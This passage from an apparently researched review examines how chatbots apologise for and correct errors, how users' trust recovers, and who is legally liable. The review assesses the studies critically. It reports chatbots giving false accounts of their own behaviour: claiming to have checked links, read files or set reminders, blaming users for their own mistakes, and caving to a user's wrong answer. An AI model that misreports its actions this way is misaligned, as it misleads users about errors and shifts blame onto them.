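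Users rarely raise the philosophers' objection that a chatbot's apology is empty. Among participants who rejected an empathic apology, only about 2% said that an AI can't be responsible, and a similar share complained of simulated emotions. Far more said that the apology contained unnecessary information. These responses show that the emptiness doesn't bother people much, but they don't refute the objection and arguably make it more urgent.

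The most promising reply treats the apology as the library's, which a chatbot could deliver much as a letter delivers a company's apology. The library has the standing to accept blame, and it can pay for damage and change its service. But someone at the library has to know about the error and be prepared to act. Otherwise the apology is the library's in name only, even if the chatbot generates the words "the library sincerely apologises".

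People often argue about what happened before one of them apologizes, so whoever then accepts blame has also agreed to an account of the facts. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to give in immediately, so Alice can't even take the apology as confirmation that the article is missing.

### Wording that works and wording that is true

If blaming outside information restores reliance best, as the experiment with the AI advisor suggests, a company has a reason to use that explanation whether or not it is correct. The paper recommends external apologies when the AI isn't human-like and the task has a right answer. According to OwnYourAI, the paper also considers whether a "deceitful" apology, which blames an outside cause for an internal fault, might sometimes be acceptable. Its example is a navigation aid that needs to keep its user calm in a dangerous situation.

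The example is not very persuasive, because a driver who believes that a faulty navigation system has merely lost its signal may keep following it. "Slow down and follow the road signs" would be just as calming without deceiving the driver. Anthropic's rules for Claude exclude even white lies, so they would not permit the false explanation.

Suppose the library's chatbot invents one reference in ten. Alice will look up every later reference if she gets an honest explanation of the error, but only half if a false story about a catalogue outage reassures her. About four of her next 40 references will be invented, and after the false story she will put about two of them in her work. A researcher who measured only her reliance would conclude that the false story had repaired her trust.

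Restoring users' reliance on a system can help them. The AI advisor had been accurate before its one large error, so participants who ignored it afterwards may well have made poorer estimates. But a false explanation restores reliance equally well for a good system and a bad one, so it doesn't help users tell which they have.

A truthful explanation is also hard to produce, because the chatbot cannot reliably determine why it invented this particular article. The library could instead write a general explanation that is true of every such error: "This article does not exist. The chatbot sometimes invents references, so search the catalogue before you use one." If the software had a record of a failed catalogue search, the message could also truthfully cite that as an outside cause.

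Companies face the same choice in public. PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* describes research by Choi in which denial was the least effective of three responses to an AI crisis. Apologies and excuses did not differ significantly, and Choi concludes that acknowledging the problem is what matters. But marketing research on chatbot crises suggests that a firm can significantly reduce the damage to its reputation through one kind of denial, blaming outside factors such as customers' misuse of the technology, as long as it also shows empathy for customers.

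If the library kindly tells Alice that she used the chatbot wrongly, it acts much like the warm AI doctor who blamed the patient. Blaming the user is sometimes fair, such as when the user asks a chatbot to make up a source, but Alice asked for a real one. After the library's reply, she may well stay a satisfied user, and she will believe that a better question would have prevented the error.

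## Corrections, repeated errors and the recovery of trust

A correction replaces false information with the right information. Alice can do without an apology, but she still needs a real article to cite. Many experiments on apologies also included a correction, so it is hard to tell whether users responded to the apology or the correction. Researchers can learn more about corrections by varying who delivers them.

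### Who corrects the chatbot

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot designed to be friendly. Drew made small talk about favourite dishes and then made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants got a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. They rated their belief in the claim before and after the correction, and rated Drew at the end, all on seven-point scales:

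| Who made the correction | Average fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

Belief in the claim fell by similar amounts in all three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. But participants rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy when Drew made the correction. One person who got the correction from Dr. Kerry decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

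Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment can't show this, because participants rated Drew's credibility only once, after the correction. Every group heard the false claim and got a correction, so there was no error-free group for comparison either. The score of 5.59 could be a fall from 6.5 or a rise from 5. Some people in the self-correction group also said their trust had not fully returned.

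Participants in the experiment did rate Drew more favorably after Drew made the correction. But Drew then presented evidence and asked them about their reasoning, so they may have been rating a second, better conversation as much as a willingness to admit error. A group in which Dr. Kerry found the mistake and Drew then accepted the correction would help to separate the two explanations.

The comparisons also seem to include fewer than 120 people. Sen and Lee assigned 40 people to each of three groups, but they report the comparisons as F(2, 99). With three groups, the second number is the number of people minus three, which implies 102 people. Their correlations are also consistent with groups of about 33 to 36. If the missing people left because of how they felt about Drew, the groups might no longer be comparable.

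In the self-correction group, people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The other groups showed almost no such link. Sen and Lee therefore advise designers to build rapport before a correction is needed. But people who had believed the false claim more strongly also changed more, and Sen and Lee did not include the strength of that initial belief among the eight predictors they tried in their models. Confiding in Drew may have made people more willing to believe the spinach claim in the first place. If so, the correlation would be a poor reason to build rapport.

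Drew raised the error unprompted because the researchers knew which claim was false. No one has identified the library chatbot's false claims in advance, so it will usually "correct" itself only after Alice complains.

### When an AI catches a human adviser's mistake

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) included the error-free comparison that Sen and Lee lacked, but the errors it studied were a human adviser's. The 157 participants played a student planning a semester's courses and followed the process through screenshots and messages. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed it. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or was alerted by an AI that monitored the conversation automatically. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

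Participants trusted the adviser less, and were less willing to use that adviser again, after the adviser missed a problem than when there was no problem to miss. They trusted the AI about equally whether it had caught a mistake or had nothing to catch. Whether the adviser had asked for the check made no significant difference.

In the version where the adviser found the problem in the rule book, they had in effect corrected their own mistake. Average trust fell most in that version, although the differences between versions could be due to chance. This is a reason to doubt that self-correction does no damage. However, people may judge a human professional more strictly than a sociable chatbot, and the adviser had not had a friendly conversation with them first.

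Kim and colleagues suggest that responsibility stayed with the adviser, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from trust ratings and never asked about responsibility. The AI was always right, and participants may have given it no extra credit because they expected it to be. In the story, the student chose the invalid course, so a direct question about blame might also have produced some self-blame.

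Suppose the library added software that checked its chatbot's references against the catalogue and displayed each correction. If the same pattern held, users would trust the chatbot less without trusting the checker more. The library would then have a reason to correct the references before Alice saw the answer. This would help her whenever the check worked, but she would not learn that the chatbot invents references, so she would be less prepared for one the checker missed.

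### Repairs that leave work for the user

A chatbot can't correct some errors without the user's help, such as when it has misunderstood a request. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, had 357 people use a simulated customer service chatbot that either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. The chatbot then tried one of four repairs or none. Two imitated people (an apology and a question), and two were more technical (an explanation and a choice of alternatives).

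TU Dortmund gives examples of each from a later experiment by the same researchers. The apology was "I apologize for my mistake. You're right." The question was "Could you please point out where I made an error?" The explanation showed scores for individual words, such as "Jeans: +0.78". The alternatives appeared as buttons.

The apology, the explanation and the alternatives all increased trust compared with no repair, but the question did not. Human-like and technical repairs did about equally well overall. Konopka and Wiesche conclude that a chatbot should repair its own error without relying on the user's help. The alternatives also needed the user's help, but only one click on a button, so the amount of work may matter more than who does it.

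Asking Alice where the error was would be especially irritating, because she has just said that the article doesn't exist. Giving her three real articles with links to their catalogue entries would be much more useful. She could choose one and check that it exists.

The later experiment, in which explanations led more people to keep using the agent, had a very similar design and may share some participants with this one. Continued use is also not clearly a good outcome. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without helping anyone check it. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier.

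### The second and third failure

Most experiments on trust repair stop after one error, but a chatbot that invents references will do it again. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, studied the effects of a machine repeating the same repair. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises, depending on the group.

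Esterwood and Robert divided the robot's trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence, which is roughly goodwill. Apologies, explanations, promises and denials all failed to restore it fully. The first three restored people's belief in the robot's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity, and denials did worst throughout.

The finding about ability is arguably good news, because people have good reason to doubt the ability of a robot that has failed three times, and expressing regret is not evidence of skill. Another robot experiment, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), found a similar division after a single failure. An apology strongly restored trust in how the robot communicated but only partly restored trust in its competence.

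Timing may explain some of the poor recovery. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, point out that Esterwood and Robert's robot may have failed again before trust had time to return. In their experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that once refused to help for 30 seconds. It said either "I'm busy" or that it had to help someone leave the building first. Average trust immediately fell from about 8 out of 10 to between 4 and 5 in both groups. By the end of the game, it had reached 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it. Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have suggested that the explanation made no difference. But this robot had refused for a good reason and then worked properly for the rest of the game, which a chatbot with a lasting fault cannot do.

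Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, spaced the failures further apart. Their 54 participants solved six puzzles with a robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, then changed little. Trust did not differ significantly whether the robot repeated one kind of failure or failed in three different ways.

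The robot's response mattered more. When the robot misplaced a puzzle piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. A vague "Something might have gone wrong with me", with an apology and a request that the participant make any necessary fixes, earned about as much trust as naming the error and correcting it. This counts against the view that trust recovers mainly because the error is corrected. However, the participants could see the puzzle and fix it themselves. Alice can't replace an invented article so easily, and a vague admission would leave her unsure which of her references to check.

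Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than if it had said nothing. If the library's chatbot invents one reference in ten at random, it has about a 65% chance of breaking such a promise within Alice's next ten references.

### Announced and demonstrated improvement

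Lead author Connor Esterwood told the University of Michigan School of Information that a robot should master a task before it tries to repair trust. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested what happens when an AI does improve in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*.

Their 300 participants judged whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and the rest were invented shapes or obscure animals such as the markhor, a wild goat. The AI was right in eight of its first ten identifications, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Nobody told participants which answers were right, but they could spot the AI's mistakes on the familiar items.

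Before the last ten identifications, four of the five groups each read a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or a notice that its underlying model had been updated. The fifth group read no message, and its trust recovered only partly as the AI improved. The promise did about as well as no message, and the denial did worst. After the update notice, participants trusted the AI more than they had at the start.

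In this experiment, announcing an update raised trust well beyond what the improvement achieved by itself. Every group saw the same improvement, and the group with the update notice differed only in what it had read and in a six-second pause that made the update seem real. This result doesn't support Sen and Lee, who cite the experiment as evidence that demonstrating improvement persuades people more than promising it.

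Pareek and colleagues suggest that the notice led users to attribute the errors to something outside the AI, much as an external-attribution apology does. A simpler explanation, based on Weiner's theory, is that the notice made the cause look temporary, since the faulty version that had given the wrong answers was now gone.

No group read about an update and then saw the AI fail to improve, so the experiment can't show how long the effect would last if the errors continued. This matters because developers update their models often, and an update notice can be true even when the new model produces as many made-up references as the old one.

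### Whether recovered trust is deserved

In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the AI was right 80% of the time at both the start and the end. People who had read the update notice trusted it more at the end than at the start, even though it had failed badly in between. They might reasonably have expected a new model to be better than the old one had ever been, but they saw no sign of this in the last ten identifications.

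If the error rate has not changed, whether recovered trust is deserved depends on what the user believed before the error. If Alice had assumed that the library's chatbot never invented references, she trusted it too much, and a repair that restores her earlier trust leaves her trusting it too much again. If she already expected one reference in ten to be false, a single false one gives her little reason to think worse of the chatbot, and she would be wrong to abandon it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that measuring trust is not enough, because it matters whether the trust is warranted.

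Some people who trusted Drew after it corrected itself had drawn an unwarranted conclusion. One said the correction showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But Drew had followed a script, and nothing in the conversation made its next health claim more likely to be true.

Users often can't discover such a mistake just by continuing to use the chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-right model persuaded them 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures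 were 38% and 48%, and participants had not learned to tell the two apart.

The questions were hard, and a model that always argues for the wrong answer is much worse than any chatbot a library would offer. But the experiments suggest that users' trust follows a model's accuracy only when they find out which answers were right. Participants relied heavily on the model from the start and became more cautious only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. Alice can easily get such evidence by searching for each article. If a correction reassures her enough that she stops searching, she loses the evidence she needs to judge whether her trust is justified.

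People who lack feedback may judge a chatbot by the answers they can check. Pareek and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar item if it had just got a familiar one right. This is sensible when the AI is equally good at both, but it works badly for references, because a chatbot that correctly cites the famous works in Alice's field may still invent obscure ones, which she is least able to recognise.

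To find out whether recovered trust is deserved, researchers have to count how many right answers and how many wrong answers users accept. Suppose a chatbot gives each of three users 40 references, 4 of them invented. One user accepts all 40, another looks them all up and keeps the 36 real ones, and the third gives up on the chatbot and uses none. The user who accepted everything would probably look like the greatest success on a trust questionnaire, and certainly would by a count of accepted references. The user who checked has the best outcome, but had to do 40 searches to get it.

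Blanchard and colleagues would also measure the steps in between. They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and between trying to check and finding the error. Most of the studies they review measured reliance and left doubt and checking to be inferred. They also warn against using satisfaction or confidence as a substitute for these measurements. In one experiment, people who searched with a language model enjoyed it more even when their decisions were less accurate.

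A better experiment on Alice's problem would start by measuring how often users check references before anything has gone wrong. The researchers would then show every participant a false reference and give one group no correction. For the rest, they would independently vary whether the chatbot announced an improvement and whether it invented fewer references afterwards. If the announcement made people check less even when the error rate stayed the same, the recovered trust would be undeserved. If people checked less only when the chatbot had improved, they would be learning from its record.

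The experiment would need to run long enough for each user to come across several more false references. Researchers should also ask users at each stage whom they blame, and record whether users report the error to the library.

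## How users respond to errors in recorded conversations

Recorded conversations, unlike most experiments, contain errors that nobody planned, and users respond however they like. Two of the main studies draw on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that the Allen Institute for AI recorded between April 2023 and spring 2024. Anyone who agreed to share the conversation could use the institute's chatbot for free, without an account. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so OpenAI was the developer and the institute was the deployer.

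### Four ways to challenge a chatbot

For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat for users who objected to an error and then objected again. Erdal first excluded conversations that were short, contained code, were not in English, or had more than a fifth of their messages flagged as toxic by software, which left 97,729. Erdal then searched for words such as "wrong" and for consecutive replies in which the chatbot apologised, read the matches, and found 24 suitable conversations. Erdal analysed six of them closely and described four things that users did.

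The first response was to contradict the claim. One user asked about the asteroid Perdix, got the wrong catalogue number and replied, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another user was blunter about a Canadian court case in which a patient called Nancy B. had won the right to refuse treatment. When the user wrote that Nancy B. had made the choice herself, the chatbot answered "You are correct" but then stated that she had been in a coma. The user eventually pasted in 175 words of accurate information, never asked why the chatbot kept getting the case wrong, and thanked it at the end.

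The second response was to test the chatbot with a question whose answer the user already had. A user looking for ancient Greek texts about Olympic victors got a quotation from the writer Pausanias and a link to the passage. The link worked, but the passage didn't contain the quotation. When the user asked for the passage's full text, the chatbot produced a longer version of the invented quotation. The user left without complaining. They had presumably lost any trust in the chatbot, but the conversation contains no sign of blame.

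Users also suggested causes for errors. The Perdix user, for example, asked, "did you hallucinate?" Some users complained, including one who got three broken links to a laptop support page and wrote, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." Erdal calls chatbots "socioinstruments" because users like this one treat them both as faulty tools and as someone who can answer a complaint. Erdal also cites an interview in which Kim Kardashian, who was studying law, described yelling at ChatGPT and telling it "you made me fail".

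These conversations can't show how common these responses are. Erdal selected users who persisted, excluding anyone who left after one false answer, and one of the two searches could find only conversations in which the chatbot had apologised. None of the users in the six excerpts complained about OpenAI or the Allen Institute, but this is weak evidence about whom they blamed, because people talking to a chatbot naturally address their complaints to it.

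### Explanations that follow from the question

Erdal's main idea is "performative accountability". When a user treats an error as something the chatbot should answer for, the chatbot generates a reply that sounds like taking responsibility, although it has no memory of why it generated the earlier answer. The reply depends heavily on the user's wording. In the Nancy B. conversation, the chatbot apologised each time the user said it was wrong. When the same user only asked for a paragraph that didn't mention her family, a subject it had made a mistake about, it rewrote the paragraph without apologising.

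One user wanted software to get around the restrictions on an iPad, and the chatbot supplied a series of links that didn't work. The user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The chatbot replied, "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user, who called this a "dick move". Under the Path Model of Blame, the confession made an accident count as an intentional act, though on Erdal's account the chatbot did not intend to deceive anyone. But the user had started by pasting in instructions for the chatbot to play an "edgy" character and make up answers it didn't know, so an onlooker might reasonably blame the user for some of what followed.

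A chatbot doesn't always confirm the user's theory. The Perdix user's guess was about right, but the chatbot rejected it and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user asked where that information had come from, the chatbot said there was no specific source. In the laptop conversation, the user hadn't suggested any cause, and the chatbot said the link might have changed "since I last checked". This external-attribution apology was false, because the chatbot had never checked a link.

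Asking a chatbot about its error seems to ensure that it gives an explanation, and the question often determines what kind, but the explanation may be false. This could affect whom people blame. If Alice asks the library's chatbot whether it invented her reference because the catalogue was offline, it might agree, and she would blame the library for an outage that never happened. If she asks whether her question was too vague, it might agree with that too, and she would blame herself. Six conversations with old models show that this risk exists, but they can't show how large it is.

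### Whether apologies bring students back

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, covered a longer period. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. Two researchers sorted a sample of 1,882 messages into 42 categories, and GPT-4o then labelled the whole collection.

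The researchers fitted two statistical models. A linear regression used the kinds of message in one week to predict how many times a student interacted with ChatGPT the next week. A Cox model estimated how soon a student's record ended. A hazard ratio below 1 for a kind of message means that students with more of those messages tended to continue for longer.

| Kind of message | Change in interactions the next week | Hazard ratio for stopping |
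|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apologises | +30.75 | Not significant |
| Student applies a theory to a problem | +17.52 | 0.02 |
| Student asks for help improving writing | +9.15 | – |
| ChatGPT gives a wrong or inconsistent answer | −9.37 | 0.01 |
| Student asks for clarification | −10.00 | – |
| Student expresses frustration | −11.93 | – |
| ChatGPT states a limitation | −12.03 | 0.03 |
| Student revises a prompt | −12.62 | – |

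The first figure means that if apologies in one week were higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, the regression predicted about 31 more interactions the next week, all else equal. Ammari and colleagues attribute this to "repair gratification", the satisfaction of having a failed exchange put right, and conclude that an apology "is worth more than a correct first answer".

That conclusion is much too strong. An apology usually follows an objection, and a student who objects has noticed the error, cares about the answer and is still in the conversation. Such a student probably has coursework to finish and would have come back anyway. As the researchers point out, the one-week gap means the later use can't have caused the earlier apologies, but a heavy assignment period could have caused both.

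The large positive figure for apologies also depends on everything else being equal, which is rare. Apologies tend to come with wrong answers, revised prompts and frustration, each of which has a negative coefficient. If all four rise by one standard deviation in the same week, the coefficients add up to about three fewer interactions the next week.

Another difficulty is that each message got only one label. In the researchers' lists, one example of an apology and one example of an inconsistent answer both begin with "I apologize for the error in my previous response." Two almost identical replies could therefore get different labels, one with the largest positive coefficient and the other with a negative coefficient.

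Counting apologies also doesn't show whether ChatGPT fixed the error. In one exchange, a student noticed that it had marked three statements as true but given the total as two. It apologised and corrected the number, and the student wrote "okay thank you". In another student's 91-turn debugging conversation, it apologised in 15 separate turns without producing working code, and the student gave up. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficient combines apologies that came with a fix and apologies that didn't. A third student kept insisting on a wrong answer to a statistics question, and ChatGPT reversed itself three times before settling on that answer. Giving in like that might please a student but leave them with a false belief.

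The Cox model is even weaker. It used 23 predictors for 36 students, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten people who stop for each predictor. Every history ended when the student donated it, so the model counted students as having stopped when they may have kept using ChatGPT. Its results also seem to imply that wrong answers keep students using ChatGPT, but it is more likely that students who use it for longer encounter more wrong answers.

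In the paper's regression, prompt revision and frustration were followed by a week of lower ChatGPT use, but neither significantly predicted stopping. This does not establish the paper's claim that students abandon ChatGPT when they have to manage its failures themselves. The drop in use is at least compatible with students finding that repeatedly rewording their requests was not worth the effort. To learn whether an apology itself brings people back, researchers have to vary the apology, as the experiments on trust repair did, with mixed results.

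In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, a companion paper on the same logs, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the ability to diagnose and recover from a chatbot's errors "repair literacy" and argue that students learn it through practice. Users' folk theories about how the chatbot works help, even when they are inaccurate. A user who thinks the chatbot "forgets" earlier messages will supply the context again, which may well work. Users can become good at repair without deciding who was at fault. But as they get better at working around errors, they have less reason to report them.

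### Users who expect too much of a chatbot

What users think a chatbot can do affects how they explain its errors. Someone who believes it read a web page will blame a false summary on careless reading, when it may never have opened the page. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such beliefs in WildChat. The chatbot there couldn't browse the web, run code, make images or remember earlier conversations. The chatbot's settings are public, so the researchers could tell when a reply described something impossible.

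O'Brien and colleagues used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then checked 754 candidates by hand. Of these, 450 contained a request that suggested a misconception. That share is high because the screening had picked out likely cases. The 450 make up about 4% of all the conversations screened, which is a minimum because the screening will have missed some. In 221 conversations, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read something online. Others seemed to expect it to calculate like a calculator (85), run code (84) or produce pictures or other non-text output (62). Some users may only have been testing the chatbot, so the researchers call these "potential" misconceptions.

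An automatic search found explicit refusals, such as "I cannot", in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, though it missed subtler refusals. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted a picture or something similar, but 25.3% when they wanted the chatbot to read a page. A text-only chatbot can falsely claim to have read something more easily than it can fake a picture. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and in another it claimed to have tested its code on a website.

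Some of the false explanations implied that the user was at fault. One person asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave only a link to it. The chatbot guessed the column names, and the program failed. It then told the user to make sure the dataset "was loaded correctly" and contained those columns. A user who believed this would have looked for their own mistake. In another conversation, the chatbot miscounted the parameters of a neural network and then explained that manual calculations "are prone to human error".

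Other users worked out what had happened. One was playing a game in which the chatbot reported drawing random numbers. The user asked how it drew them, suspecting that it had "just made them up and claimed to be using a call". The chatbot then admitted that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". This looks like the iPad confession. The user's theory was correct this time, but the reply alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

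O'Brien and colleagues point out that web access depends on how a chatbot is set up as well as on the model. This matters for accountability because the developer trained a model that would claim to have read pages it had never seen, but the deployer chose not to connect it to the web and could have displayed a notice saying so. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such notices because users can't rely on asking the chatbot what it can do.

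Users may not learn from failures they can't see. Among IP addresses with a request to read something online, 18% made such requests in more than one conversation. None of the 62 requests for pictures and the like came from an address that made one in another conversation. People may stop asking once the chatbot clearly refuses, but they may also have stopped using it, and several people can share one address.

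### Conversations with newer systems

The models in WildChat and in the students' histories are long out of date. Many current chatbots can search the web, so broken links should be rarer, and "since I last checked" could now be true. People probably still contradict and test chatbots in much the same way, but how often they do so and how the chatbots reply may well have changed. Erdal's study doesn't cover a later release of WildChat, which adds 3.8 million conversations, many of them with newer OpenAI models.

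The largest recent collections record programmers working with coding agents, which edit files and run commands as well as answering questions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct the agent or push back. It cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues in which users pushed back against the output in 41% of turns. The 41% figure is not an error rate, because a user may object to work that matches the request but not what they had in mind.

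*SWE-chat* (2026), whose September 2026 version covers 707 software projects, divides pushback into three kinds. Users report that something is broken, reject the agent's work, or correct it by redirecting the agent or supplying missing information. A user who supplies missing information may be admitting that the first request was incomplete, or may be annoyed at having to spell out the obvious. In one session, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. A third correction of that sort would be hard to read as self-blame, but a first could express either self-blame or annoyance.

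Programmers find out quickly when code doesn't run, so these logs probably contain more objections than conversations about history or health would. *MonitrLLM* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and adds users' own ratings and comments. Of its 194 conversations, 45 contained a failure, and satisfaction averaged 3.02 in those and 4.54 in the rest. Only seven of the 45 involved factual errors or hallucinations. Their average rating was 3.57, which suggests that users found some other failures more annoying. One of these users had a problem very like Alice's. The model invented sources when given a link, and it fixed the entry only after the user supplied the correct title.

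### Errors and blame that logs miss

Users who blame themselves have little reason to tell the chatbot. In the students' logs, "no i meant" and "i mean" count as prompt revision, but either phrase could come from someone who thinks they asked badly or from someone who thinks ChatGPT misread a good question. Negative feedback can also follow a poor prompt or a refusal, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) set out to rule out both explanations.

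Even general dissatisfaction is hard to detect in what people type. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from users' messages when those users had reported being dissatisfied. Reports of dissatisfaction made up 17.8% of the labels, which is also about what random guessing would score on the paper's measure; perfect detection would score 100%. The best result for English conversations was up to 15 percentage points above guessing. If dissatisfaction is this hard to detect, researchers are unlikely to be able to tell from messages whom a user blames.

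Users don't object to every error in the logs, sometimes because they don't notice it. In one of the conversations O'Brien and colleagues read, someone asked for the Earth's effective temperature in what looked like a homework problem. The chatbot answered about 0.6 kelvin, or roughly −272°C, and the user went on to the next question. A study that finds errors through users' objections would count this answer as a success. The user may have missed the mistake, or may have spotted it and corrected it on paper, and the conversation doesn't show which.

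Much of the blame for an error arises after the conversation has ended and involves other people. Alice's manager, for example, has never used the library's chatbot. Another WildChat user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, and the chatbot confirmed that it had set one, although it had no way to do so. If the user relied on it and missed the call, they owed an apology to the person expecting it, and the log would not contain anything the user said about whose fault it was.

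## Disputes and legal rules on who answers for a chatbot

Only people and organisations can be ordered by a court to pay for a chatbot's error, so each party has a reason to argue that another should have prevented it. The disputes that reach a court or the newspapers are a small and unusual sample, but the parties have money or a reputation at stake, unlike participants in an experiment.

### The airline that disowned its chatbot

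Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date of their ticket. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the discount. Air Canada refused because it did not give the discount after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

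Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. To win, they had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was wrong and carelessly made, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused it from liability for wrong information from its human staff.

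In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The famous "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument and may be stronger than what the airline meant. Rivers decided that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was as responsible for its answers as for any other page. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

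The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (Two of the decision's sums are each out by ten dollars in the airline's favour, so the damages should have been $670.88.)

Most of the people YouGov polled would probably approve, since they put the blame on the company using the chatbot.

The decision is well known but narrow. It doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a conversation shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody considered whether a developer shared the fault. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so it is unclear whether a company with a clear disclaimer would do better. The duty of care came from the relationship between a business and its customer, so it may not extend to Alice, who may have paid the library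 nothing.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Judges expect much more checking from lawyers than Rivers expected from an airline passenger. In September 2025, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 in the employment case *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Twenty-one of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in his opening brief were invented. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and filed it without reading the result. He said he hadn't known that ChatGPT might make things up. The court said lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source.

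Alice made nearly the same mistake when she copied an unchecked reference into a briefing. But the legal profession requires lawyers to check citations and gives them access to the databases they need to do it, so the obligation and capacity in the Path Model of Blame are both unusually clear. Not knowing that chatbots can invent citations was no excuse, because the court treated understanding the tool as part of the job. Alice works in a personnel office, and perhaps nobody there told her what a chatbot can get wrong.

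However, the court refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted it to the fakes.

A lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) tried to check one of the cases ChatGPT had given him by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, and made clear that he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the error promptly instead of standing by the cases after the court questioned them.

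OpenAI was not a party to either case. The fines concerned only the lawyers' duties to the courts, so a judge in another lawsuit could still find that a developer had been careless too.

### Warnings to a reader who already had doubts

A notice telling users to check a chatbot's answers may help its developer in court, though it does not help a lawyer who ignored it. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT generated a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, according to ABA Journal.

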